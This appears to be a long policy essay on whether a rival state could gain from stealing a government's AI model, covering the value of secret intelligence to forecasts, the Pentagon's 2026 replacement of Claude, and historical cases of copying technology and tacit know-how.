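Secret information can greatly improve the forecast on one question while barely changing the average across many. Suppose public evidence justifies a 30 percent forecast on each of 20 questions. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the expected Brier score is 0.21. On one question, the government also has an agent who reports whether the event will happen and is right nine times out of ten. The forecast should rise to 79 percent if he says yes and fall to 5 percent if he says no. This lowers the expected score on that question by 60 percent, from 0.21 to about 0.08. Averaged over all 20 questions, the improvement is only 3 percent, which a study with about 100 questions would probably miss.

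The choice of questions makes the problem worse. Researchers can score a forecast only if the answer becomes public, and Stastny and Lehner's questions usually resolved on reports from outlets such as the BBC and Reuters. The public may never learn whether the neighbour's new torpedo works, or whether a minister is taking bribes from a foreign government. Spies have the most to contribute on questions like these, and forecasters without clearances would do badly on them, but tournaments can't easily include them.

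These forecasts also cover the wrong time scale for some decisions. Questions on the classified market usually stayed open for several months to a year, and the Metaculus Cup runs for about four months, so neither measures tactical warning, which means detecting an attack hours or days before it comes. The prime minister's judgement of whether the neighbour's ships will sail tonight might depend on a photograph taken an hour ago or an intercepted order to load fuel. A better model could read the photograph more reliably, but it could not make up for not having the photograph.

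In a negotiation, a secret can be valuable without improving a forecast. Suppose the neighbour offers to leave the port alone in return for $100 million a year. It would secretly accept $40 million, and the prime minister would pay up to $90 million. Her adviser might correctly put the chance of a deal at 80 percent with or without information about the neighbour's limit. But she might settle at $70 million without that information and hold out for $45 million with it. The secret would then save her $25 million a year without changing her adviser's Brier score.

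Besides a forecast, leaders want to know what would happen if they acted, such as whether the neighbour would back down if an ally sent ships. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems much worse at these conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts told its writer that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. It is unclear whether secrets would help more with these questions than with ordinary ones. A stolen record of how the neighbour's cabinet discussed the ally would bear directly on the question, but the cabinet might change its mind once the ships arrived.

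Some leaders may not want forecasts. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why the classified market had so little influence, and 56 percent gave answers related to a lack of interest in probabilities. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market. If accurate probabilities rarely change what leaders do, better secrets and better models won't help much until someone presents the results in a form leaders will use.

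### Decisions that depend on a secret

Spying can only reveal what somebody already knows or what a sensor can detect. If a neighbouring country's president hasn't decided whether to blockade a port, no agent can steal the decision, though one might learn what he is worried about. The outcome of an election in a third country depends on millions of people who haven't voted yet, and most of the evidence is in polls and newspapers. The evidence on whether a coalition government will survive the year, or how badly sanctions will hurt an economy, is also largely public. On questions like these, a rival with a good AI model and no spies would probably advise its leaders about as well as a government with both.

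Secrets are most likely to be decisive when a small group has already settled something, is hiding it, and would act before outsiders could work it out. Examples include surprise attacks, secret alliances, hidden weapons programmes and the limits a government has given its negotiators. Secret quantities can also be decisive. If a prime minister learns that the neighbour's navy has fuel for three weeks rather than six, she can plan to outlast a blockade, and she probably could not work out the exact figure from public documents. These are inferences from how secrets work, because the studies above tested few or no such cases.

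Such decisions are rare, but a single one can matter more than a year of routine advice. A government with the best model but no source in the shipping ministry could do worse on the night of the blockade than a rival with an open-weight model and an agent there. The advisory edge therefore depends much more on keeping some feeds secret than others. Losing exclusive use of a stream of economic reports might barely affect the advice, but losing the one agent who knows the date would leave the adviser with its 30 percent, however good the model was.

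## Can the way a model is built into government be copied?

A rival could steal the documents and code that describe how a government uses its AI model, but it would have to build the working arrangement itself. The nearest thing to a public test came in 2026, when the Pentagon took a little over seven months to remove Anthropic's model, Claude, from its systems. The Pentagon already owned the data, networks and software around the model, and it kept its platform and users throughout. A rival without these would probably need longer, but one that already has a working system could probably fit a stolen model into it within months.

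### Six things that connect a model to a decision

*Data connections* are programs that fetch records from each source and turn them into something the model can read. Sources in a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline said analysts used the Maven platform to organise satellite images and drone footage, which then went to Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets.

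*Security accreditation* is official permission to run software on a particular network. In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to get it for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Accreditation can be slow even for ordinary software. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the magazine that installing Microsoft Office there takes months. Tucker reports that the military's version of ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work.

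*Prompts and workflows* set out what the model should do and in what order. A workflow is a series of automated tasks. In the port example, it might collect the night's ship movements, compare them with past exercises and draft a paragraph for the morning.

*Validation* means testing the arrangement on cases with known answers. The prime minister's staff could run theirs on the neighbour's last ten spring exercises and count the false alarms. They would have to repeat the test after changing the model, because each model makes its own kinds of mistakes.

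*Legal authority* determines who may use the model and for what. Differences in permission, not in the model, explain why other parts of the American government were using Claude more while the Pentagon was removing it. *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, in Business Today, cites Anthropic's own figures showing that use by federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in a year.

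The last piece is a *place in the briefing cycle*, the routine by which papers reach a leader. Suppose the prime minister's security committee meets every Tuesday and officials need two days to clear a paper. An estimate that the model finishes on a Monday will reach the committee eight days later. A rule letting urgent estimates skip the queue would shorten that wait, whereas a model ten times faster would not.

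| Piece | What a thief could copy | What the rival would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Data connections | The code | Connect its own sources, which keep their records differently |
| Security accreditation | The test reports | Review the software for its own networks, or accept the risk of not doing so |
| Prompts and workflows | All of them | Adjust them to its own model and questions |
| Validation | The results, which list the system's known weaknesses | Test its own arrangement |
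| Legal authority | The rules and contracts | Decide who may use the system and for what |
| Place in the briefing cycle | Templates and timetables | Persuade its officials to send the estimates up and its leaders to read them |

The developer's terms of use would not bind a thief, which is an advantage because the Pentagon's trouble with Claude began with those terms.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

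In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that fire without human involvement. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, a senior Pentagon official warned that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". He was threatening Anthropic, so he had little reason to exaggerate the Pentagon's dependence on Claude. Another official conceded that competing models were "just behind" for specialised government work.

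On 27 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced on social media that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He allowed six months to phase out its products. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven*. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement, and American forces kept using Claude in the war.

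The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers almost at once. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours. They also quote the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, which expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Lockheed had contracts to protect and would have wanted to sound untroubled.

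Some of the staff and contractors who did the work were less relaxed, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times in March. They thought Claude was better than the alternatives and were slow to give it up. Some were still building workflows with it, and one agency's chief information officer planned to delay in the hope of a settlement. An official said staff were using Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets that Claude had handled before. Maven was a particular problem because many of its prompts and workflows had been built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A source expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

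Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, gave the longest estimate in the Reuters report. He thought certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) attributes the figure to Pentagon users, but it seems to be his alone. Saunders knew the process from helping the military bring in chatbots, though a contractor who does this kind of work may also be inclined to stress how hard it is.

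Shorter estimates came from people who wanted the change to look manageable. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the models was simple. Senior Pentagon officials expected it to take more than a month, according to heise's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*, and the Pentagon's head of AI said engineering work on several other models had begun. On 12 March Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, confirmed that its products still worked with Claude, according to TradingPedia's *Palantir Maintains AI Ties to Anthropic Despite Pentagon Flag* (2026). On 20 March a Marine colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven.

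The Pentagon also ran a test, described in *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. From early March, 25 "power users" in five regional commands, who already relied heavily on the department's AI tools, tried models from OpenAI, Google and others. The models responded differently to the same prompt, and tailoring the prompt to each model improved the results. A senior official claimed that users had resisted the alternatives less than expected, but declined to share any measurements or rankings. The test ran on a platform separate from Maven, so it could not show how well the new models worked there.

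The Pentagon signed AI agreements for classified networks in May, but not with Anthropic (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). The suppliers included Nvidia, whose Nemotron models are open, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*.

The six-month deadline passed in late August with the work unfinished. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the move was 90 percent complete and Maven had already switched. He expected to finish the rest by the end of the month. Vincent reports that he also claimed troops on Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a strong interest in the replacement going well.

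The BBC's sources, former defence officials and contractors, several of them anonymous, gave a different account. They said Claude was still being used in the week before 5 October for intelligence analysis and operations against Iran, including through Maven. Some of them may have preferred Claude or had work that depended on it, but several gave similar accounts, and by Michael's own figure a tenth of the work had not moved. Both accounts could be partly right if Michael was describing Maven's standard setup while some users kept older workflows running.

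On 5 October the department said, in reply to questions from the BBC, that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. It gave MeriTalk the same statement. Six days later Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS that the replacement had already happened and that operations had not suffered (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). He also said that the ability to switch models drives Palantir's commercial growth. His claim that the switch did no harm therefore also promoted Palantir's business, though he was in a good position to know.

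Even the end date is slightly uncertain. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), relaying CNBC, reports that on 20 November an interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, and he answered "Not for sort of war activities" and not for supply-chain work. His answer is narrower than the October statement and does not rule out other uses.

### What the seven months measured

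The estimates look contradictory partly because people were timing different things.

| Who gave the time | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Source close to Palantir | Minutes, in Scientific American's summary | Installing a different model |
| Senior Pentagon officials | More than a month | Replacing Anthropic's products |
| One contractor in the Reuters report | Months | Recertifying systems that ran on Claude |
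| Joe Saunders | 12 to 18 months | Certifying a new system in place of an old one |
| Hegseth's order | Six months | Ending all use |
| Pentagon statement of 5 October | Seven months and a week | From the order to the reported end of all use |

Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed that "these things are not just plug and play". The Pentagon had its own data, its own engineers and the company that built Maven, and Anthropic was expected to keep up its service during the change. A rival with stolen weights would find the work harder because it would have no help from the developer. If it also took seven months, a stolen copy of a model on public sale would probably have fallen behind the free models by the time it was fully in use, though a copy of a secret model might still be ahead.

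The case may also suggest that a rival with its own equivalent of Maven could change models as the Pentagon did, whether it stole the new one or downloaded it. The Pentagon removed Claude, the only language model on its classified systems, in the middle of a war, and carried on working. Maven's users roughly doubled between January and September, the period in which this happened. Many of them may never have used a language model, but the growth suggests that the platform did not depend on Claude.

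These readings are consistent if a government can fit a new model in months but needs years to build the system around it. Project Maven began in 2017 and needed nine years and a war to reach 100,000 users. The seven months would then be the time needed to fit a new model, and the nine years would be a better guide for a rival that lacks the rest of the system.

But the seven months is a poor measure even of that part. Claude stayed in use during that time, so the figure is the time until the last use ended, not the time until a replacement worked. Staff spent some of that time waiting because they hoped for a settlement, and the courts gave them grounds to. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in one case, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled against it in another. A rival installing a model it wants would not have staff delaying in the hope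 of getting the old one back.

The replacements were also good. Michael expected rivals to match Anthropic's best models every month or two, although Bloomberg reported that some experts thought its newest, Mythos, was far ahead. If Claude had been much better than any other model on sale, the Pentagon could have finished replacing it on the same day and ended up with worse advice.

Outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon ended up with worse advice, because it has published no measure of quality. The public has only reports of which models users preferred, and these conflict. Michael's troops preferred ChatGPT, while a contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A useful comparison would have asked Maven the same questions, with known outcomes, before and after the change.

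The depth of the integration also affects how easily a model can be replaced, or used by someone who steals it. In March Kahn described the military's Claude as closer to a chatbot than to a system that carries out long tasks by itself. It sat on top of existing software and appeared only in certain places. A chatbot is the easiest kind of model to replace and the easiest for a thief to start using, since an analyst can paste documents into a chat window on the first day. Replacing a model and using a stolen one will probably both get harder as governments give models longer tasks and connect them to more systems.

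### Buying computers and reorganising work

Economists studied a similar problem when firms bought computers. In *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) compared the computers, work practices and productivity of roughly 300 large American firms. They found that computers were associated with larger gains in firms that had also reorganised, for example by giving teams of employees more say over their work. In economists' terms, reorganisation was a complement to computers. The firms made these choices themselves, so part of the pattern may be that well-run firms do both, but the finding fits what happened inside individual companies.

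One of these was a medical-products manufacturer that Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000) call "MacroMed" in *Beyond Computation*. It bought flexible, computer-controlled machines, but its workers kept running them the way they had run the old ones. The managers eventually moved the machines to a new site and staffed it with hand-picked young employees who did not know the old methods. Productivity rose so much that the managers ordered the factory's windows painted black to stop competitors from looking in. Competitors could have bought the same machines, but they could not easily have bought the knowledge of how to work with them.

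This evidence suggests that a stolen model would, at least at first, improve a rival state's decisions less than it improves the owner's. If the neighbour in the port example gives the prime minister's model to its naval staff, who still write a forty-page assessment every quarter, the assessment may be better written but will still arrive only once a quarter. Unlike a firm, a government has no profit figure, so it may take longer to notice that a purchase has failed.

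### Copying the form without the function

The visible parts of integration are easy to copy. The United Arab Emirates approved its 32 cabinet advisers at a single meeting, and any other government could approve the same list just as quickly. Getting ministers to use the advice is harder, and an imitator might do no more than approve the list.

Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2013), in *Looking Like a State*, argue that reforms in poor countries commonly fail this way. Governments pass model laws and set up agencies that resemble those of well-run states, partly because donors reward them for it, but the agencies don't do the work of the ones they copy. Pritchett and his colleagues call this "isomorphic mimicry", after harmless animals that have come to look like dangerous ones. The imitation can itself do harm, because a government that appears to have reformed is under less pressure to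 do so.

An experiment in India shows that a system can stay in place after it stops working. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, studied a scheme in Rajasthan that recorded whether government nurses came to work and docked the pay of the worst absentees. Attendance rose sharply at first. Then the local health administration began to excuse more and more absences, and within a year and a half the scheme had no effect. Another government could have copied the monitoring, but it didn't improve attendance once officials stopped acting on it.

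The same thing can easily happen with AI advice. The staff of the American official who wants every product run through AI first could comply by pasting in a finished memo and ignoring the reply. Or suppose the neighbour steals the prime minister's briefing template, which has one line for the model's estimate and another for the analyst to explain any disagreement with it. The prime minister's analysts fill in the second line when they have something to add, but the neighbour's officers may lose their posts for contradicting an estimate the admiral likes. They write "no disagreement" on every form, so the neighbour learns nothing from an exact copy of the template.

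This evidence comes mostly from poor countries with weak administrations, and not every rival resembles them. A state with a capable civil service and leaders who want to hear bad news may be able to copy the function as well as the procedure. But stealing a procedure does not give a state the willingness to use it properly.

### Learning from the leader's mistakes

A state that starts late can avoid mistakes that others have already made. Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian, made this argument about industry in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), writing that countries that industrialised late could begin with the newest machinery. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. A rival that read the story could, without stealing anything, write its software for several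 models from the start and keep its prompts where engineers can easily change them.

A newcomer might also skip old systems. Much of the early labour in Project Maven went into assembling data, and a small state with a dozen databases could give them a common format before connecting any model. MacroMed's new site worked for a similar reason, because nobody there had anything to unlearn. A newcomer could also settle its legal questions first. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation partly because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory influence it through updates. A government that runs open weights on its own machines does not have that problem. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports Sankar's argument that institutions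 should keep control of the weights when they need to. The Pentagon now uses some open-weight models, so part of its replacement for Claude is available to anyone.

How much time this saves is hard to estimate. Few rivals start from nothing, and the ones most able to build an AI adviser, such as China, have large bureaucracies with old systems. Latecomers can also read only about the mistakes that became news. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic reached the courts and the newspapers, but the many small corrections that made Maven usable mostly did not, so a latecomer would still have to hire the people who made them or repeat their work.

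A latecomer that did get this far would have something more durable than a stolen model. Prompts written for one model lose some of their value when a better one replaces it, as the Pentagon's 25 testers found. The platform, the approvals process and the habit of reading the estimates last longer, and the Pentagon's platform outlasted a model that had been deeply embedded in it. This durability also helps the owner, because a rival that copies this year's model has to copy another next year, while a government that has learned to fit models into its work can do it again with whichever model is best, and ought to be quicker the second time.

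## Can trained staff and their know-how be acquired?

A rival can hire, bribe or train skilled people, but this takes longer than copying a file, and part of what an analyst knows is of little use to another government. In the past, stolen designs saved some time but left most of the work to do, and they helped most where the thief already had people who understood them. Model weights are easier to use than a stolen design because they can be run as they are. A rival would therefore need few experts to run a stolen model and would depend more on people who know how to use its answers. Nobody has measured how long that skill takes to learn in government work, and a good model can probably teach some of it.

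### What written instructions leave out

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied seven British laboratories that were building a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had kept the laser secret for two years before announcing it in 1970. The laser was small and cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. But nobody Collins spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories succeeded by visiting or telephoning one that already had a working laser, or by taking on someone who had worked there. Of the 12 links through which the knowledge spread, four involved a person moving for a long period.

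In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave an example of what the articles left out. For the laser to work, the wire between a heavy capacitor and the top electrode had to be short. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, but people who had only a circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench, so the wire was too long and the laser didn't work. The diagram was correct, but it didn't show how long the wire should be, and its readers had no reason to think this mattered.

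Experienced laser builders could also be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be extremely precise. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice found it impossible. But another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the lack of contact between laboratories wasted perhaps six months and £2,000.

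Collins's laser study is small and covers one device, and it doesn't show that written knowledge is always insufficient. Collins accepted that someone could reinvent the laser without reading anything. One British laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. The problem also arises outside laser building. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes Russian measurements of sapphire crystals that Western scientists repeated only in 1999, about 20 years later. He attributes at least some of the delay to missing know-how.

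The French and British laboratories could almost manage without the Canadians because they already knew a lot about lasers. Economists call this ability to learn from others *absorptive capacity*. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argue that it depends largely on what the firm already knows, which would explain why firms that do their own research are better at using other people's.

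The same theft can be worth a lot to one rival and nothing to another, depending on how much each already knows. The gain should be largest for a rival that knows enough to use what it stole but doesn't already know nearly everything.

### Copying the atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons are a hard test of whether know-how can be copied, because states have tried to copy them with enormous budgets and excellent scientists. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if all the designers retired without training successors, a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge, which people can store, copy and transfer "by impersonal means", such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge can't be transferred that way.

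Part of the evidence comes from interviews with American nuclear weapon designers, which MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* presents at length. In the 1980s they used computer programs of up to a million lines, but they counted a prediction as "pretty good" if the measured explosion came within 25 percent of it. Experienced designers had a feel for which parts of a program to trust. One interviewee thought that a newcomer needed five years to become useful and that full training could take ten. One estimate put the number of good designers in the country at about fifty. One designer tried to write a secret textbook containing everything he knew and gave up.

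The designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests. But MacKenzie notes that the minority in the laboratories who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement mattered.

The Soviet Union tried to copy the American plutonium bomb without acquiring the people who had built it. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, received them in the second half of 1945 and decided that copying the American bomb would be safer than relying on his own team's design. The Soviet Union tested the copy in 1949, after four years of work, slightly longer than the original American project had taken. Khariton first asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later said that his scientists had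 to repeat all the American calculations and experiments.

The documents still helped by letting the Soviet team pursue fewer approaches at once. The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, though any such figure is a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. The four years also include building an industry to produce the plutonium, so they don't show how long the design alone would have taken.

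Britain had the people but less money. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, whose memory of the work was outstanding. They compiled a working manual, mostly from memory. Britain began its own project in 1947 and tested a bomb in 1952. Dennis points out in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, that Britain and the Soviet Union both relied on Fuchs, but only Britain had him in person.

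Britain took longer than the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb, even though its mission to Los Alamos had given it more know-how. This was partly because other British organisations were reluctant to release skilled staff and no member of the mission had seen every part of the work. The Soviet project had Stalin's full support. A rival with determination and resources can therefore make up for some missing know-how.

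Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer. The record seems to support this. American officials believed that Pakistan had received a proven design from China and still had several years of work to do. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* gives some evidence against it. It describes an American experiment in the 1960s in which three young physicists, with no weapons experience and only unclassified sources, tried to produce a credible design. They succeeded, but never had to build it.

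### Bombers, fighters and factories

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japan, and the Soviet Union kept them. Stalin ordered an exact copy in 1945, and it first flew in May 1947. The work went quickly partly because the engineers had complete aircraft to take apart and a large aircraft industry. They used a Soviet engine from a design bureau that had built American engines under licence before the war. They still had to recalculate many parts because American factories measured sheet metal in inches and Soviet ones in millimetres. The copy was already going out of date by December 1947, when the United States flew the B-47 jet bomber.

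Modern fighters have been harder to copy. Years of cyber-espionage did not let China quickly match the American F-22. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue that weapons are now so complex that a copier needs experienced designers, specialised suppliers and test facilities, which it can't steal. Engines were a particular weakness for China. By contrast, Germany could imitate Britain's new battleships within a few years before the First World War, because its existing shipyards and steelworks could do most of the work. China's fighters have improved since 2019, so this is evidence of a long delay, not a permanent barrier.

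East Germany's industrial espionage worked better. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) compared the information East German informants sent from the West between 1970 and 1989 with the gap in total factor productivity between East and West German industries. Total factor productivity is the output a firm gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The gap narrowed in industries where informants sent more information. One standard deviation more information (a large but not extreme increase) cut it by 7.3 percentage points, according to the Washington think tank ITIF (2022).

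Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower by the end of the Cold War. Even with the spying, the gap was large. According to ITIF (2020), which drew on an earlier version of the study, West German productivity was 3.6 times East Germany's. Together, these figures suggest that East German productivity was roughly 28 percent of the West German level, and would have been roughly 24 percent without the spying.

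Most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, and it was especially large in industries that were already close to the West German level. Electronics did particularly well, with a 41 percent increase in productivity in the earlier version. That fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument, since an industry that is nearly as good as its rival has engineers who can understand the rival's documents. But the estimates depend on separating the effect of stolen reports from that of the government's other spending on the same industries, which is hard.

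The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) reports that stolen technology often led Soviet engineers into technical dead ends. Spying can also compete with a country's own research, and a country that stops doing research may gradually lose the ability to use what it steals.

| Case | What the copier acquired | What it already had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | A detailed diagram and description | Strong physicists, but no industry to make plutonium | A test after four years, perhaps one or two years sooner than otherwise |
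| British atomic bomb | The memories of more than twenty participants | Good scientists and limited resources | A test after five years |
| Soviet copy of the B-29 | Three complete aircraft | A large aircraft industry and a suitable engine | First flight after about two years |
| Chinese stealth fighters | Data on American designs | A growing industry with weak engines | No quick match for the F-22 |
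| East German industry | Twenty years of reports | Factories making similar goods | A somewhat smaller gap with West Germany |

These cases differ mainly in how much the copier still had to make for itself. The engineers copying the B-29 could measure a finished part and already had an engine. Khariton's team had a good description but no plutonium. The East Germans had working factories and received new information for two decades, so they could use each report to improve what they were already making. Speed also mattered less to them than to the bomber engineers, because a better way of making transistors was useful even if West German firms had already adopted it.

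### Weights run as delivered

Someone who steals a model's weights needs only the right computers and software to run the model as well as its owner can. They don't need the know-how that went into training it, whereas someone who steals an aircraft drawing still needs a factory to use it.

PCR, a method for copying DNA, is a closer comparison than bombs. Dennis describes how it at first depended on one technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Manufacturers later built the method into a machine, and users now need only learn to work the machine. Stealing a model's weights is like stealing that machine. The thief can use the model but doesn't acquire its developers' skill, so it can't design a better one. But a thief who steals algorithmic insights is in something like Khariton's position and needs skilled people to turn them into a model.

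Running a very large model across many chips takes some expertise. But open-weight developers and volunteers publish software and instructions for doing this, and any government that already runs such models has staff who know how. A rival could prepare for a theft by practising on free models. If a state has experienced engineers, a shortage of specialist staff would probably delay its use of a stolen model by weeks rather than years. This is an inference, because no state is publicly known to have put stolen weights into service.

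A state that steals the model's file doesn't also get the staff's knowledge of when to believe the model. Its analysts would be like the weapons designers, who had powerful programs but needed years to learn where the programs went wrong. For example, the prime minister's staff may have found that their model exaggerates the danger of every naval exercise that includes submarines. A neighbour that stole only the weights would have to discover this for itself.

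### Does practice improve the results?

There is little direct evidence on how much experience with AI improves an analyst's work. Most of it comes from programming, where results are easier to check.

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, ran an experiment in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Many were new to the main tool, a code editor called Cursor. The only programmer with more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor worked faster with AI, which suggests that practice helps, though one person's result is weak evidence.

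The tools have since improved a great deal. In a 2026 follow-up, METR thought newer tools were probably speeding programmers up but could not reliably measure by how much, partly because some programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The slowdown it found earlier is therefore probably out of date. The programmers' misjudgement of their own speed may be more lasting, because it suggests that people can use a tool for weeks without noticing whether it helps, and so need someone to measure the results.

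Other evidence from 2026 suggests that a capable person can learn quickly. The builder of the Metaculus Cup's winning bot spent about four working weeks on it. He was the best of many entrants, so most people would presumably need longer. Some of the skill also goes out of date, because prompts written for one model work less well on the next. A rival that started late would therefore have less to catch up on.

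How fast someone learns depends partly on how soon they find out that they were wrong. A programmer runs the code and knows within seconds. An analyst who uses AI to estimate the chance of a blockade within two months may wait two months to find out whether one happened. Mandel and Barnes scored the forecasts of 15 Canadian analysts, who made about 100 each over roughly six years, or around 17 a year. At that rate, an analyst would need several years to learn, for example, that she trusts the model too much about coups and too little about elections.

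Practising on past crises would be faster, but the model's training data includes how those crises ended, so its advice will look better than it would have been at the time. The analyst could use an older model whose training data stopped before a given crisis, but then she would be learning the faults of a model she no longer uses.

### Engineers and analysts

People who work on an AI adviser have two rather different kinds of skill, and a rival would get different things from hiring them.

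A model engineer runs the model, fine-tunes it, connects it to documents and writes the scaffold. These skills are useful in almost any country. An engineer who has spent two years making a model search naval records accurately could do the same for a neighbour's navy once they learned how its records are organised. Companies also compete legally for such people, so a government may be able to hire one who has never worked on a secret system but knows most of the same things.

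An analyst interprets the model's output and turns it into a briefing. Much of her skill is knowledge of particular places and people, which may be of little use to a foreign state that recruits her. The prime minister's naval analyst knows that the neighbour holds an exercise every spring, but the neighbour knows its own exercises better than she does. She also knows that the prime minister stops reading after the first page and distrusts the defence minister's figures. This improves her briefings at home, but the neighbour's president may read everything and trust his defence minister completely.

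The neighbour would therefore value her mainly as a source of secrets, like the stolen file on its own navy. An analyst who studies a third country, such as the grain exporter, would also be worth hiring for her skill.

Analysts can also be harder for the owner to replace than engineers. The owner can hire a new engineer within months, though at high cost. Replacing an analyst who has followed one navy for 15 years could take nearly that long, unless she has trained a successor. A rival might therefore hire the owner's analysts mainly to weaken the owner, even if it had little use for them itself.

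### Hiring, bribing and debriefing

Scientists have long spread techniques by changing jobs. Dennis reports that in the 1930s, laboratories often could not build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, without help from a former student of its inventor. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted one in Washington, he hired a graduate of the inventor's group in Berkeley. The group had published many papers, but hiring someone who had done the work was safer than relying on the papers alone.

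A government can openly recruit AI engineers, but not another government's cleared analysts, who would break the law by passing on secrets. It may instead look for an insider who will stay in their job, or persuade someone to defect. Pakistan, for instance, appears to have learned how to enrich uranium through A.Q. Khan, who had worked at the European enrichment company URENCO.

The best-documented AI case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that train large models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*, prosecutors alleged that he copied confidential material to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. In June 2022 he was reportedly discussing a job as chief technology officer with a young Chinese technology company, and he later founded a company in China, Zhisuan. The stolen material covered Google's AI chips, its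 networking equipment and the software that coordinates thousands of chips, but the reports don't mention model weights.

Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors described more than 500 files at the trial, while a 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000. Both say that Ding had an intern use his Google identity card to hide his absence while he was in China.

Ding was offering his own services along with his employer's methods. A Zhisuan document claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He also applied to a Shanghai programme that recruits overseas experts, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). The history of the bomb and the laser suggests that replicating the platform would be harder than the document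 implied. It is unclear whether Zhisuan ever built one.

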